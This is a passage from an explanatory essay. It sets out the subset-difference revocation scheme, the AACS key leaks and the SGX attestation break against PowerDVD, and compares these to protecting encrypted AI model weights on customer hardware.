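*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) introduced a much better compromise, the subset-difference method. The players form the bottom row of a tree in which every point above them branches in two. For any point in the tree and a second point somewhere below it, the players under the first point but not under the second form a group. Each group has its own key, which only its members can work out. The publisher divides all the allowed players into such groups and encrypts the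 film's key once for each group.

With eight players, numbered 1 to 8, the publisher needs one group to exclude player 3, "everyone except 3". Excluding 3 and 6 takes two groups: the left half except 3 (players 1, 2 and 4) and the right half except 6 (players 5, 7 and 8). Excluding 1 and 3 takes three groups, because both are in the same half. The groups are player 2, player 4, and players 5 to 8.

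Three is the most that two revoked players can require. In general, excluding *r* players takes at most

2*r* − 1

encrypted copies of the key, however many players exist. Revoking 1,000 players out of a billion takes at most 1,999 copies, or about 32 kilobytes.

In exchange, each player has to store more. A player belongs to billions of groups and can't hold a key for each, so it stores a smaller set of secret values called labels and calculates the keys from them. For each point above it, the player stores one label for every side branch on the path down from that point, which means *k* labels for a point *k* levels up. From each label it can calculate the key of any group that leaves out all or part of that side branch. The calculation works only downwards, so the player can never produce the key of a group that leaves out the player itself.

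A tree with 2³⁰ players has 30 levels above the bottom row, so the player stores

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 30 = 465

labels, plus one key for use when nobody has been revoked, which makes 466. For *N* players, the total is about ½(log₂*N*)². At 16 bytes each, 466 labels take up less than 8 kilobytes, which even a cheap player can hold.

### What happened when the keys leaked

In early 2007, hobbyists extracted AACS keys from player software on ordinary computers and published them, including one that opened many films at once. Takedown demands only spread that key further. The organisation behind AACS revoked the compromised keys, and owners of the affected software had to install an update to play new films. Discs with the new protection reached shops in May, and at about the same time somebody published a key that opened those too.

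The revocation worked as designed. The old keys didn't open the new discs, and other players kept working. But revocation couldn't keep the next key secret, because player software still had to hold keys on computers that hobbyists controlled. Each revocation gained the studios only the time it took to extract another key.

The version of AACS for ultra-high-definition discs moved the keys into a TEE. On computers, the player program PowerDVD kept them in Intel's SGX and had to pass attestation to receive them. SGX.fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers ran PowerDVD on an outdated machine, extracted the attestation keys, and used them to get the disc keys, which would let anyone play the films outside SGX.

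Intel's attestation could show that a machine was out of date, but PowerDVD accepted such machines because asking home users to install low-level updates was impractical. A developer that releases weights will face the same pressure whenever a big customer is slow to update its servers. Withholding the key could interrupt the customer's service, but accepting its outdated servers would let a thief exploit a weakness that the manufacturer has already fixed.

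### How far the comparison holds

A developer could use the subset-difference method to protect an encrypted model. Each new version, like a new disc, would carry encrypted copies of its key that chips known to be compromised can't decrypt. This would suit customers who keep their computers off the internet. With an online key server, a simple list of blocked chips is enough. Revocation is also easier for a developer than it was for the film industry, because a developer probably has thousands of machines to manage rather than a billion and knows who owns them.

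Revoking a leaked key protects less for an AI developer than for a film studio. Studios keep releasing new films, and each one is worth protecting by itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that studios release 300 discs a year and take three months to revoke a leaked key. They lose the older discs and 75 new ones, but the next 225 that year are safe until another key leaks. Now suppose a developer releases one leading model in January and the next in December. If the January model's key leaks in February, the thief has the complete model for ten months before the developer replaces it, and the stolen copy keeps any dangerous abilities even after that.

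AACS also benefited because its attackers wanted attention. They posted keys on public forums, so the organisation knew which ones to revoke. Naor and colleagues included a way to trace which players' keys a pirate decoder contains, but the investigator must first obtain the decoder. Someone who steals model weights for a government or a criminal group can run them privately and publish nothing, so the developer might never learn that it had an attestation key to revoke.

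It therefore makes sense for a developer to decide which models to send out based on what would happen if one leaked. Keeping encrypted weights in a customer's building may be adequate for a model that competitors will match within months. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a defence that the hardware's owner can break with $1,000 of equipment is too weak. The developer should keep that model's weights in data centres where it controls or closely supervises physical access.
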